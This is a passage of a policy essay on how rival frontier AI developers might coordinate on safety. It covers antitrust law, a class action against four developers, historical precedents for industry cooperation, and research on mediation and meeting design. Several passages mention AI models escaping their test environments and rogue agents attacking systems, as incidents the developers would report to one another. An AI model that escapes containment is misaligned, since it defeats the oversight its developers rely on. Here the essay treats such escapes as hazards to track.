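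The plaintiffs' case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the other leaders' posts that day as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver or for legislation, which the plaintiffs present as proof of intent. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

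The plaintiffs object only to rivals slowing down together. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they accept a company's right to slow down on its own and to ask the government for rules or exemptions.

The alleged agreement is the weakest part of the case. Musk endorsed an opinion ("Dario is right") but promised nothing, and Hassabis said the details needed work. Altman did promise to copy Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, but letting evaluators in doesn't limit what a company produces. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something. Still, several weeks of private talks have probably left emails and notes, and a court could order the companies to hand them over.

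Even a doubtful case is dangerous for a developer, because private plaintiffs who win under the Sherman Act receive three times their loss, and one defendant may have to pay the whole sum. Suppose 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and a court found that an unlawful slowdown had reduced the value of a year's subscription by a tenth. Their loss would be $240 million and the award would be $720 million.

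None of the four companies immediately responded publicly to the suit. Lehane had already said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and go to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Koenig's *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the judge on 27 October to refuse.

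*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge denied SpaceXAI's request to separate itself on 16 November. The ruling did not settle whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement, and the suit was still a proposed class action. Three days later, The Legal 500 said the San Francisco judge had yet to answer the main question.

In a separate suit, four non-profit groups asked a California state court on 12 November to stop all five frontier developers from building or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The two suits don't contradict each other, because a company that stops under a court order has not made an agreement with its rivals.

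### Why "it was for safety" is a weak defence

The US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code banned engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry couldn't defend its agreement by arguing that competition was harmful. The *Buist* plaintiffs likewise argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

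Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause because a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. This is a limited distinction, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The size of the danger is a better distinction, but a judge would have to accept a disputed forecast before relying on it.

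Two cases about cars involve a different problem, in which rivals cooperated on cleaner technology and then avoided competing over it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay devices that reduce smog. The defendants had presented their joint work as research for the public good. They settled that year through a court-approved agreement called a consent decree, admitting no wrongdoing but accepting a ban on such a conspiracy.

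In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. The two companies and Daimler had held technical meetings and agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites this case in discussing the AI companies' plans. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers fill the cleaning-fluid tank.

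The car cases matter most for AI safety standards. Suppose five developers agree that outsiders will test every model for at least ten days. Each developer can still allow longer tests and advertise them. If they instead agree that nobody will test for more than ten days, they are doing what the carmakers did. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns in Clubic's article that a joint decision to leave out safety measures could lead to that accusation.

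Neither car case tested an agreement to be safer than the law requires, so the engineers' case is the greater legal threat to an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much wider exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

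FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. The regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with common commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

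Several former enforcers, including former FTC commissioner Álvaro Bedoya, think safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who took over the division after Assefi, also suggested that existing law was sufficient, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

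The lawyers who see serious risk are mostly concerned with agreements to slow innovation or limit output, not with safety work. Vinson & Elkins accepts joint testing and threat sharing but considers the rule of reason a fragile basis for a pact to slow innovation. Holland & Knight thinks a safety reason is unlikely to save an agreement that a court regards as a naked limit on output. Kanter's view of safety work is consistent with both positions, since he too distinguishes such work from a cartel.

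Some experts disagree about whether the law allows agreements on pace. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law on ancillary restraints protects agreements that prevent one. This argument would be strong for a delay attached to joint safety work, but it is harder to apply to a general slowdown, where the delay is the whole project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down. They could have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them. Judges would still look at what the protocols did, and the September statements are already evidence.

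For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Some believed that courts could deal with such an agreement under the rule of reason. One replied that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. The replies were anonymous and the Chamber chose the panel, so they are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

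A convener can reasonably invite companies to share incident reports, test models and write open standards without waiting for Congress, but the government needs to be involved before companies set limits on the pace of development.

### Lawful routes

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can cooperate without a waiver in several ways, which offer different degrees of protection. They are listed below roughly from quickest to slowest.

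A company can start by admitting evaluators, publishing test results or delaying a model on its own, leaving rivals to decide for themselves whether to copy it. It should announce its plans without making them conditional on what rivals do. "We will delay this model by six weeks" is safer than "we will delay it if OpenAI does", which looks like an offer. In its essay on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such conditional promises may solve the trust problem in a stag hunt, but they are legally riskier than unconditional ones.

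The next route is a standards body. Under a 2004 American law, a standards organisation that notifies the agencies is judged under the rule of reason and is liable for actual rather than triple damages. The organisation must be open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The planned Standards Authority, with three large companies as founders, would have to show that it met these conditions. The law protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part. An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives similar protection to companies that register joint research, but Holland & Knight warns that it would only partly cover a pacing agreement.

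Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department before starting it and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers advisory opinions. Speed is a concern, and one of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies, but quick replies are possible. In 2020 the department promised answers within seven days on projects to fight COVID-19. A letter doesn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, but a court may find its reasoning persuasive.

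General guidance would help too, but the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Two policy groups, ITIF (in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026) and ICLE, want to bring back a rule that presumed many collaborations lawful if the participants held no more than 20% of the market. That would do little for the five frontier developers, whose combined share of the market for the most capable models is surely far higher. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, suggests that the agencies confirm that the rule of reason normally applies to joint work on standards and safety testing, which would be more useful to these developers.

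A government-sponsored voluntary agreement offers stronger protection. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can have officials bring competitors together for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials then supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the approved plan have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the pandemic. It might suit joint defence against rogue AI agents, but using it to slow AI development would be harder because the act exists mainly to increase supply.

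An invitation from the president doesn't by itself protect companies from competition law. The White House Accord gave its signatories no immunity, as The Legal 500 points out. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that officials knew about and approved their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave the companies no protection.

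Legislation would give the most certainty and probably take the longest. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain capability, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period between models would work this way. An exemption would instead let the companies choose the limit themselves. Two of the Chamber's experts doubted that Congress would write a good one, and another warned that industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Companies may generally lobby together for either kind of law, so a convener can host talks about what to ask Congress for, as long as the companies don't start applying the proposed limits among themselves.

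### Rules for a meeting

Mondaq's article advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges and keep making their own decisions. For a meeting between rival developers, this leads to a few practical rules:

- **Competition lawyers attend every session.** They can stop a discussion as soon as it strays. If it continues, their clients should leave and have the minutes record that they left.
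- **The convener circulates a written agenda in advance.** "Reporting escapes from test environments" is a good item. "Next year's models" is not. Accurate minutes later help to show what the companies did and didn't discuss.
- **Nobody discusses prices, customers, launch dates or plans for future training.** A safety engineer can describe a flaw without saying which product it will delay.
- **Sensitive data goes through a third party.** Each company might send its incident records to an independent body, which removes names and dates and returns only the technical lessons.
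- **Each company decides separately what to do afterwards.** It should record its own reasons, especially if it then delays a model.

The same rules apply to dinners, phone calls and text messages between chief executives. Altman expects to meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan. A private conversation about how fast to develop AI would give the *Buist* plaintiffs much better evidence than a social media post would.

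These precautions make it practically impossible to negotiate a limit on pace in an ordinary meeting, because such a limit would control launch dates and training plans. The companies can still discuss how to measure capability or what to ask Congress for. If they want to settle the limit itself, they should do it under a statute or an agreement that the government formally supervises.

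## Choosing the convener and the participants

Governments have interests of their own, and the companies may speak more freely to a host who can't punish them. These are reasons to consider a convener outside government, even if the companies need government supervision to settle a limit on pace. Whom the convener invites also matters, because a company left out of the talks may be able to undo whatever the others agree to.

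### Four kinds of convener

A host can influence the companies through rewards and penalties, or by being well informed and trusted. Peace Science Digest, which summarises research on ending wars, calls these capability leverage and credibility leverage. Governments have by far the most capability leverage, while the other possible hosts rely mainly on credibility.

| Convener | Neutrality | Leverage | Confidentiality | Legal cover |
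|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Doubtful, since it regulates the companies and buys from them | Strong | Mixed, because of public-records laws and leaks | Strong, but only under a formal procedure |
| Industry body | Good among members, poor for outsiders | Moderate | Good among members | Some, for open standards and registered research |
| Research institute | Good if no developer pays for it | Weak | Good, especially for holding data | None of its own |
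| Respected individual | Depends on the person | Personal influence only | Good for a first conversation | None |

The US government's power over the companies makes it a difficult host. In June 2026 it barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had to suspend the models for every customer, according to WTOP News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). If officials had invited Anthropic to safety talks then, its negotiators would have been thinking about restoring access to the models as well as about the terms of a safety agreement.

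The Frontier Model Forum already has confidentiality rules and lawyers who know the subject, but SpaceXAI would attend as a guest of its competitors. A research institute can hold data that a company would never give to a rival or a regulator. But its neutrality depends on its funding, and an institute that gets a third of its budget from Google can't easily mediate a dispute between Google and OpenAI. A respected individual can get chief executives to accept an invitation they would refuse from each other, as King Charles did, but usually has no staff to check whether they keep their promises.

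No private host can promise to keep discussions secret from a court. The subscribers suing four of the developers could seek notes from a meeting at a think tank just as they could seek emails.

### SEMATECH

In the 1980s, American chip makers were losing their market to Japanese competitors. In 1987, 14 of them, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH to do joint research on manufacturing methods. The National Research Council's account of SEMATECH's origins stresses this outside threat. The members made up about three-quarters of the US industry, according to the National Academies, and the Defense Department paid almost half of the roughly $200 million annual budget.

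The government funded SEMATECH without taking control of it. Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme, and the government's representative on the board had no vote, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*. SEMATECH could not sell chips, so it would not compete with its members. It also had legal protection from an early version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. More than 575 consortia had registered under the act by the end of 1995, according to Ham, Linden and Appleyard's *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*.

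*Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (1995), by Larry Browning, Janice Beyer and Judy Shetler, uses interviews, observation and documents to study how the consortium's members came to trust each other. The paper describes a confused beginning, followed by what it calls a moral community, in which people and companies contributed to the industry without asking for an immediate return. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, came to run the consortium, and IBM and AT&T gave it valuable production processes. Early gifts like these encouraged others to give. Most of the formal structure came later and grew out of what members were already doing. The study covers only one consortium, which survived, so it can't show that the gifts caused the trust.

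Despite Noyce's prestige, many of the companies at first held back their best engineers, and by 1990 critics were complaining that SEMATECH had achieved little, according to MIT Technology Review (2011). After Noyce died that year, his successor, William Spencer, chose the people he wanted and pressed their chief executives to release them.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared the research spending of 71 American chip companies, six of them SEMATECH members, between 1970 and 1993. They allowed for each company's usual spending, its age and the state of the industry. Members cut their research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales relative to non-members. A cut of 1.4 points is about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

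Irwin and Klenow think research spending fell because the members were duplicating less of each other's work. In their model, each of the 14 members pays in 1% of its sales and the government matches it. If the members are the same size, each has access to joint research worth 28% of its own sales. If each dollar of joint research replaces nine cents of a member's own, the member can cut its own research by about 2.5% of sales. After paying its 1%, it spends about 1.5% of sales less than before and knows just as much.

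The companies chose whether to join SEMATECH, and Irwin and Klenow could not fully correct for this self-selection. Their estimates of SEMATECH's effects on profits and productivity were much less precise, so its part in the industry's recovery remains unclear.

A joint institute for AI safety research could have the same effect. Each developer might cut its own safety budget, learn as much as before and spend the savings on capabilities. A convener who wants more safety research, not just cheaper research, should therefore ask each company to keep a minimum safety budget of its own as well as contribute to the institute.

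SEMATECH's fees also kept smaller companies out. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5%, and one with sales of $3 billion 0.5%. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved from developing production methods to giving grants to equipment makers. A convener can reduce the risk of such departures by writing down the purpose of the talks and asking the members before changing it.

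### Pooled airline data

In 1997 a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal airline accidents within ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. A government official and an industry executive chair it together, and its members include airlines, manufacturers, and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. The team studied past accidents, estimated how much risk each possible fix would remove, and chose the fixes that removed the most risk for their cost. Members then adopted them voluntarily.

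The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% over about a decade, and partly credits the team's work. There was no comparison group, and airliners were getting better warning equipment in the same years, some of it required by regulators. The team probably helped a good deal, but nobody can say how much of the drop it caused.

The airlines also needed someone to hold their data. Since 2007 they have sent flight recordings and voluntary crew reports to a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the US government. MITRE removes identifying details and looks for hazards that no single airline would notice. An airline can compare itself with the average but can't look up a named competitor. The FAA generally doesn't punish crews for honest mistakes they report, which gives them a reason to keep reporting.

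People can find a hazard and still fail to remove it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found 15,214 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near that airport. The records of these encounters existed before the collision, but nobody with the authority to move the helicopter route had moved it.

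AI developers could send incident records to a similar body, but five companies are harder to anonymize than dozens of airlines. If each developer receives the average number of escapes from test environments, it can use its own figure to work out the average for the other four. A description of an unusual incident might also identify the company. The stakes are different too, because airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals, while Anthropic's reputation for safety is part of what it sells. The body holding the data should probably keep the counts confidential.

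### Replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, wealthy countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. The treaty's members then set up expert panels to advise on how quickly industry could manage without CFCs. Engineers from companies that used the chemicals sat on the technical committees with officials and academics. These engineers often knew which substitutes worked because they were testing them.

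Electronics companies used one of these chemicals to clean circuit boards. In 1989, AT&T, Northern Telecom and several others founded the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection with help from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The cooperative shared replacement methods freely, even with companies that had not joined.

In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in wealthy countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the panels much of the credit for the speed. But the treaty was already forcing companies to find substitutes, and from 1990 the United States also taxed CFCs. The electronics companies competed on their products, not on how they cleaned them, so sharing a cleaning method gave away little competitive advantage.

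Frontier developers have no comparable deadline, so they have less reason to give away what they learn. Governments were also important in all three industries. They paid for SEMATECH, regulated the airlines and banned the chemicals, so the three cases are poor evidence about a convener with no official support. None of the cases required companies to develop their main products more slowly, either.

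### What mediators have achieved

Research on international crises compares different styles of third party more directly. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, analysed crises between 1918 and 2001. They compared facilitation with proposing terms and with the use of rewards and penalties, which they call manipulation, though it needn't involve any deceit. Druckman and Waters (2006), in *Research Digest*, summarise the results:

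| Mediator's approach | Effect on reaching a formal agreement | Effect on tension afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Smallest | Largest reduction |
| Proposing terms | Middle | No reduction found |
| Applying pressure | Largest | Less reduction than facilitation |

Pressure can make a deal more attractive than walking away. But it reveals less than facilitation does about what each side can accept, which may be why facilitation did more to reduce tension. Beardsley and his co-authors recommend a balance of styles.

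Later work weakens the case for gentle mediation. In *Sticks and carrots for peace*, Ruhe and Volg (2021) reanalysed published evidence on the years after a crisis. They found that peace was more stable after crises in which a mediator had applied pressure than after crises with no mediator, although the difference faded after several years. They found no such link for gentler mediation. In a reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley accepted that gentler mediation had a less positive effect than he had first estimated, but defended almost all his other conclusions.

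All these historical studies have a selection problem, because mediators and governments choose which crises get mediation. Fey and Ramsay cite an estimate that 30% of crises from 1918 to 1996 had a mediator. Suppose mediation had no effect, and that of 100 crises, 50 are easy and end in agreement 80% of the time, while 50 are hard and do so 20% of the time. If mediators take on 24 easy crises and 6 hard ones, 68% of the mediated crises will end in agreement, compared with 42% of the others, so mediation will look very effective even though it did nothing. If mediators mainly took on hard crises, the same comparison could hide a real benefit.

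Leaders who are ready to settle may also want a mediator. According to *Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley, 2010), they often want political cover for concessions that would be unpopular at home. An AI executive might too, since it is easier to tell investors that an independent expert proposed a rule than that a rival did.

Experiments can reduce the selection problem because the researchers decide who gets a mediator. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined the historical record with experiments on human subjects. Mediation was again associated with more agreements, and also with shorter crises and more satisfied participants. Mediators who applied pressure were more effective than those who only facilitated. However, the experimental subjects had far less to lose than a government or a chief executive.

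For AI talks, the evidence favours dividing the work between two conveners. The White House could press the companies to make commitments, as it may have done when they accepted the accord's dates in December. A facilitator with no power over the companies could hold the meetings in which they explain what they can't accept and why. One convener would struggle to do both, because a company is unlikely to describe its weaknesses to someone who can use them against it.

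### Chief executives or deputies

Chief executives can commit their companies, but they know less than their engineers about how a test environment fails, and they bring their feuds to the talks. Deputies are more likely to know the details and less likely to have sued one another, but they may spend weeks on a text that their chief executives then reject.

SEMATECH needed both chief executives and technical staff. Irwin and Klenow report that about 220 of its 400 technical staff came from member companies, for periods of 6 to 30 months, and that executives said technology spread most easily through personal contact. Yet Spencer couldn't get the best people until he went to their chief executives. The leaders of AI companies might likewise approve the purpose of the talks and then leave the drafting to their staff, as advisers did much of the drafting at Camp David in 1978.

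Each chief executive should give the deputy a written mandate before the talks begin. It might allow the deputy to agree to report escapes within seven days but require them to ask before accepting a shorter period. A convener who can't get such a mandate from Musk or Zuckerberg will know before arranging the talks that the deputy may not be able to commit the company.

### Leaders, laggards and smaller companies

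How many companies must attend depends on what the convener asks them to do. Five developers form ten pairs that could warn each other about incidents. If SpaceXAI stays away, six pairs remain, so sharing warnings is still useful. But if the other four would limit their pace of development only when all five do, an agreement to limit it would fail without SpaceXAI.

Inviting the least willing company also has a drawback. If every decision must be unanimous, the agreement can be no stricter than that company will accept. Judging by their safety grades, a testing standard that SpaceXAI could meet immediately might require nothing new of Anthropic. The convener could invite all five companies to the opening discussion but let any group of them go ahead on matters that don't need everyone.

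The same approach could suit smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. They needn't attend every meeting about frontier models, but they should see a draft standard before it becomes a condition of selling to large customers. Including Chinese developers would be harder, since an American government host might not want them there.

### Unofficial talks and outsiders

Scientists have sometimes kept talking when their governments could not. The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War and elsewhere met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They attended as individuals, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments. Some also advised those governments and could pass the ideas on to them.

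At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake sensors to detect secret nuclear tests. Within months the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. The Americans considered three too few, and the test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests. The scientists had got their idea to national leaders, but they could not resolve the disagreement between the governments.

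The International Dialogues on AI Safety use a similar approach, and have brought together leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The statement gave negotiators wording that scientists on both sides had already accepted. It did not bind any developer, and nobody has shown that it changed how a company trains its models.

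Rival companies can't copy this format exactly. A scientist who works for OpenAI remains its employee even if she attends "as an individual", and a court may treat what she tells a competitor as information from the company. University scientists could discuss limits on the pace of AI development with less legal risk, as long as they don't pass one company's private plans to another.

Governments and civil society groups have a stronger claim to take part when an agreement affects people outside the companies. They may also notice when a standard mainly protects the companies that wrote it. But an engineer is less likely to describe an embarrassing failure in front of a regulator and a campaign group. One solution is to keep the technical meetings small, publish the resulting draft, and require the companies to answer outside objections before adopting it.

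### The G7 lunch in June 2026

On 17 June 2026 President Macron hosted a working lunch on AI at the G7 summit in Évian, France. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Arthur Mensch of Mistral ate with President Trump and other national leaders. Macron had invited 12 technology leaders in total, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

The chief executives agreed more than their feuds would suggest. Amodei asked the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Altman supported the call for cooperation, according to InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026). Altman and Hassabis each argued for his own plan to set standards. But the two-hour lunch ended without a joint statement or a formal commitment, Exame's *No G7, Amodei e Hassabis pedem coalizão liderada pelos EUA* (2026) reports.

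The lunch shows why a convener should not expect such an event to produce a deal. Nobody had set the lunch up as a negotiation, so it would be unfair to call it a failed one.

The two most powerful politicians at the talks, Macron and Trump, both had a stake in the subject. Macron wanted France to depend less on American technology, and Mistral is a French company. Trump's government had just blocked Anthropic's models. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reports that Macron criticised the American restrictions and that Canada's prime minister warned against relying on a few AI providers. The participants had to divide their attention between the rival companies' own safety practices and a dispute between governments over who could use the models.

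SpaceXAI apparently did not attend, since it is not on the guest list in Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026), though that list may be incomplete. Meta sent its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, instead of Zuckerberg. Agreement among the three chief executives at Évian therefore left out the two who later helped block the self-regulatory body.

The group was also too large for candour. If all 12 technology leaders came, they and the seven G7 leaders had about six minutes each, not counting the guests from other countries. A larger group is also more likely to leak. If each person has a 5% chance of telling a reporter what happened, the chance that at least one does so is about 26% with six people and 62% with 19. The lunch was closed to the press, yet an Axios article, reposted as Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), quoted Altman, Amodei and Hassabis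 at length within days. They may have been happy to see those remarks in print, but executives who expect to be quoted will mostly say what they would say in public.

### A host for the incident warnings

The proposal for developers to warn each other when a model escapes its test environment needs a much smaller meeting. A research institute that takes no money from any of the five companies could invite one deputy and one competition lawyer from each, and later hold the incident records, as MITRE does for the airlines. A nonvoting government observer could follow the work, as one did at SEMATECH. The institute could show the plan to the Justice Department before the companies send the first warning.

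Someone other than the convener may need to invite SpaceXAI. Musk might refuse an unknown institute but accept a call from someone he respects, and that person wouldn't have to attend the talks. The caller should ask what Musk would want changed before he sent a deputy. If he still refused, the other four could start without him and send SpaceXAI the technical warnings anyway, since agents that escape from SpaceXAI's systems could attack theirs.

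## Setting the agenda and running the discussion

Once each company has agreed to send a deputy, the facilitator has to decide what the deputies will do at the meeting. Research supports some of the usual steps much better than others, and most of that research comes from experiments on students.

### What talking adds

People in prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperate more when they can talk, even though in theory talk should change nothing in a one-off game, because each player gains by defecting whatever they have promised. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of such experiments and found that pure self-interest was worst at predicting the effect of language. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, so the average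 person who could communicate cooperated more than roughly 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) investigated why. The researchers recruited 334 people in Amsterdam and paired them to play a game once. If both players cooperated, they got €8 each, and if both defected, they got €4 each. If only one defected, that player got €12 and the other got nothing, so defecting paid €4 more whatever the other player did.

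| Before choosing, the pair | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Did not meet | 21% |
| Met in silence for ten seconds | Slightly more than 21% |
| Talked for two minutes without making promises | 43% |
| Talked freely for two minutes | 77% |

He and his colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the total gain to people working out whether the other person was the cooperative type, and the rest to people not wanting to break a promise. Merely seeing the other person had very little effect. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports that talk about the task increased cooperation and unrelated talk did not. So a group photograph or a dinner spent discussing football would probably achieve little.

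*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a review of six decades of experiments, found that communication and sanctions increased cooperation more than any other feature it examined. This is good evidence for holding a meeting, but it doesn't show how to run one.

### Interviews and a list of facts

The facilitator should start by interviewing each deputy alone. The facilitator can ask what went wrong in the company's own incidents, what the deputy wants to learn from the others, and what would make the deputy walk out. The facilitator will then know which deputy to ask about each topic, but should get permission before raising anything a deputy said in private.

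The interview also lets participants rehearse what they know before the meeting. According to PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, people are more likely to mention facts only they know if someone has asked them to recall relevant information beforehand.

Without such help, groups often overlook those facts. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. Of the 18 groups in which every member read everything, 83% chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member. These groups still had all the information between them, but only 18% chose A.

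The students knew that other members might have different information, so reminding people of this is not enough. Discussion didn't correct their first impressions either. Only seven of the 38 groups chose A, and each of those happened to include at least two people who had preferred him from the start.

Widely known facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of five deputies has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to all five then has an 83% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer, which makes the problem worse.

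Later experiments confirmed the pattern. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that, in a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when every member had all the facts. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid people for finding the best option, but their groups still found it less often than they would have by guessing. Forgetting was a large part of the problem, which is a good reason to put the facts in writing.

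Before talks on incident reporting, each company could send the facilitator a page on times its models escaped test environments, covering how staff noticed, how long that took, and what would have helped. The facilitator would combine these into one list without names and let each deputy correct it before the meeting. If two companies disagreed about a fact, the facilitator would list both versions.

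It makes sense for the deputies to exchange facts in writing and use the meeting to discuss them. In *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* (2011), Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues combined 94 studies and found that teams working through virtual channels shared more of the information that only one member had, but were less open in general.

### The Chatham House Rule

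Deputies will want to know who might hear what they say. Many meetings use the Chatham House Rule, named after a London institute for international affairs that adopted it in 1927. Chatham House states that participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. The Rule can apply to all or part of a meeting.

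People often remember that they can't name the speaker but forget that they also can't say who else was there. The Rule protects speakers' identities, but it doesn't keep what they say secret. If a deputy from Google learns how SpaceXAI's test environment failed, she may describe the flaw to Google's engineers, which is the purpose of the meeting, but she may also describe it to a journalist.

With only five companies taking part, an unusual incident can reveal which company it happened to, even if nobody names it. Chatham House holds some events off the record when the Rule isn't strict enough. The deputies could use the Rule for general discussion and a written confidentiality agreement for technical details, though neither would prevent a court from ordering them to disclose what was said.

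### Easy topics or hard ones first

Starting with an easy topic lets people who distrust each other see a promise kept before much depends on it. Maoliang Ye and colleagues tested something similar in *One Step at a Time*. Groups of four played a game, much like a stag hunt, in which everyone gained if all four contributed. Groups whose stakes started low and rose slowly cooperated more at high stakes than groups that started with high stakes.

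But a group can spend all its time on easy topics. The Oslo Accords of 1993 postponed talks on Jerusalem, refugees and Israeli settlements in the hope that interim steps would build trust. Trust fell instead, and the later talks failed. The delay was only one of many causes, but the case shows that starting with easy topics doesn't guarantee progress on hard ones later.

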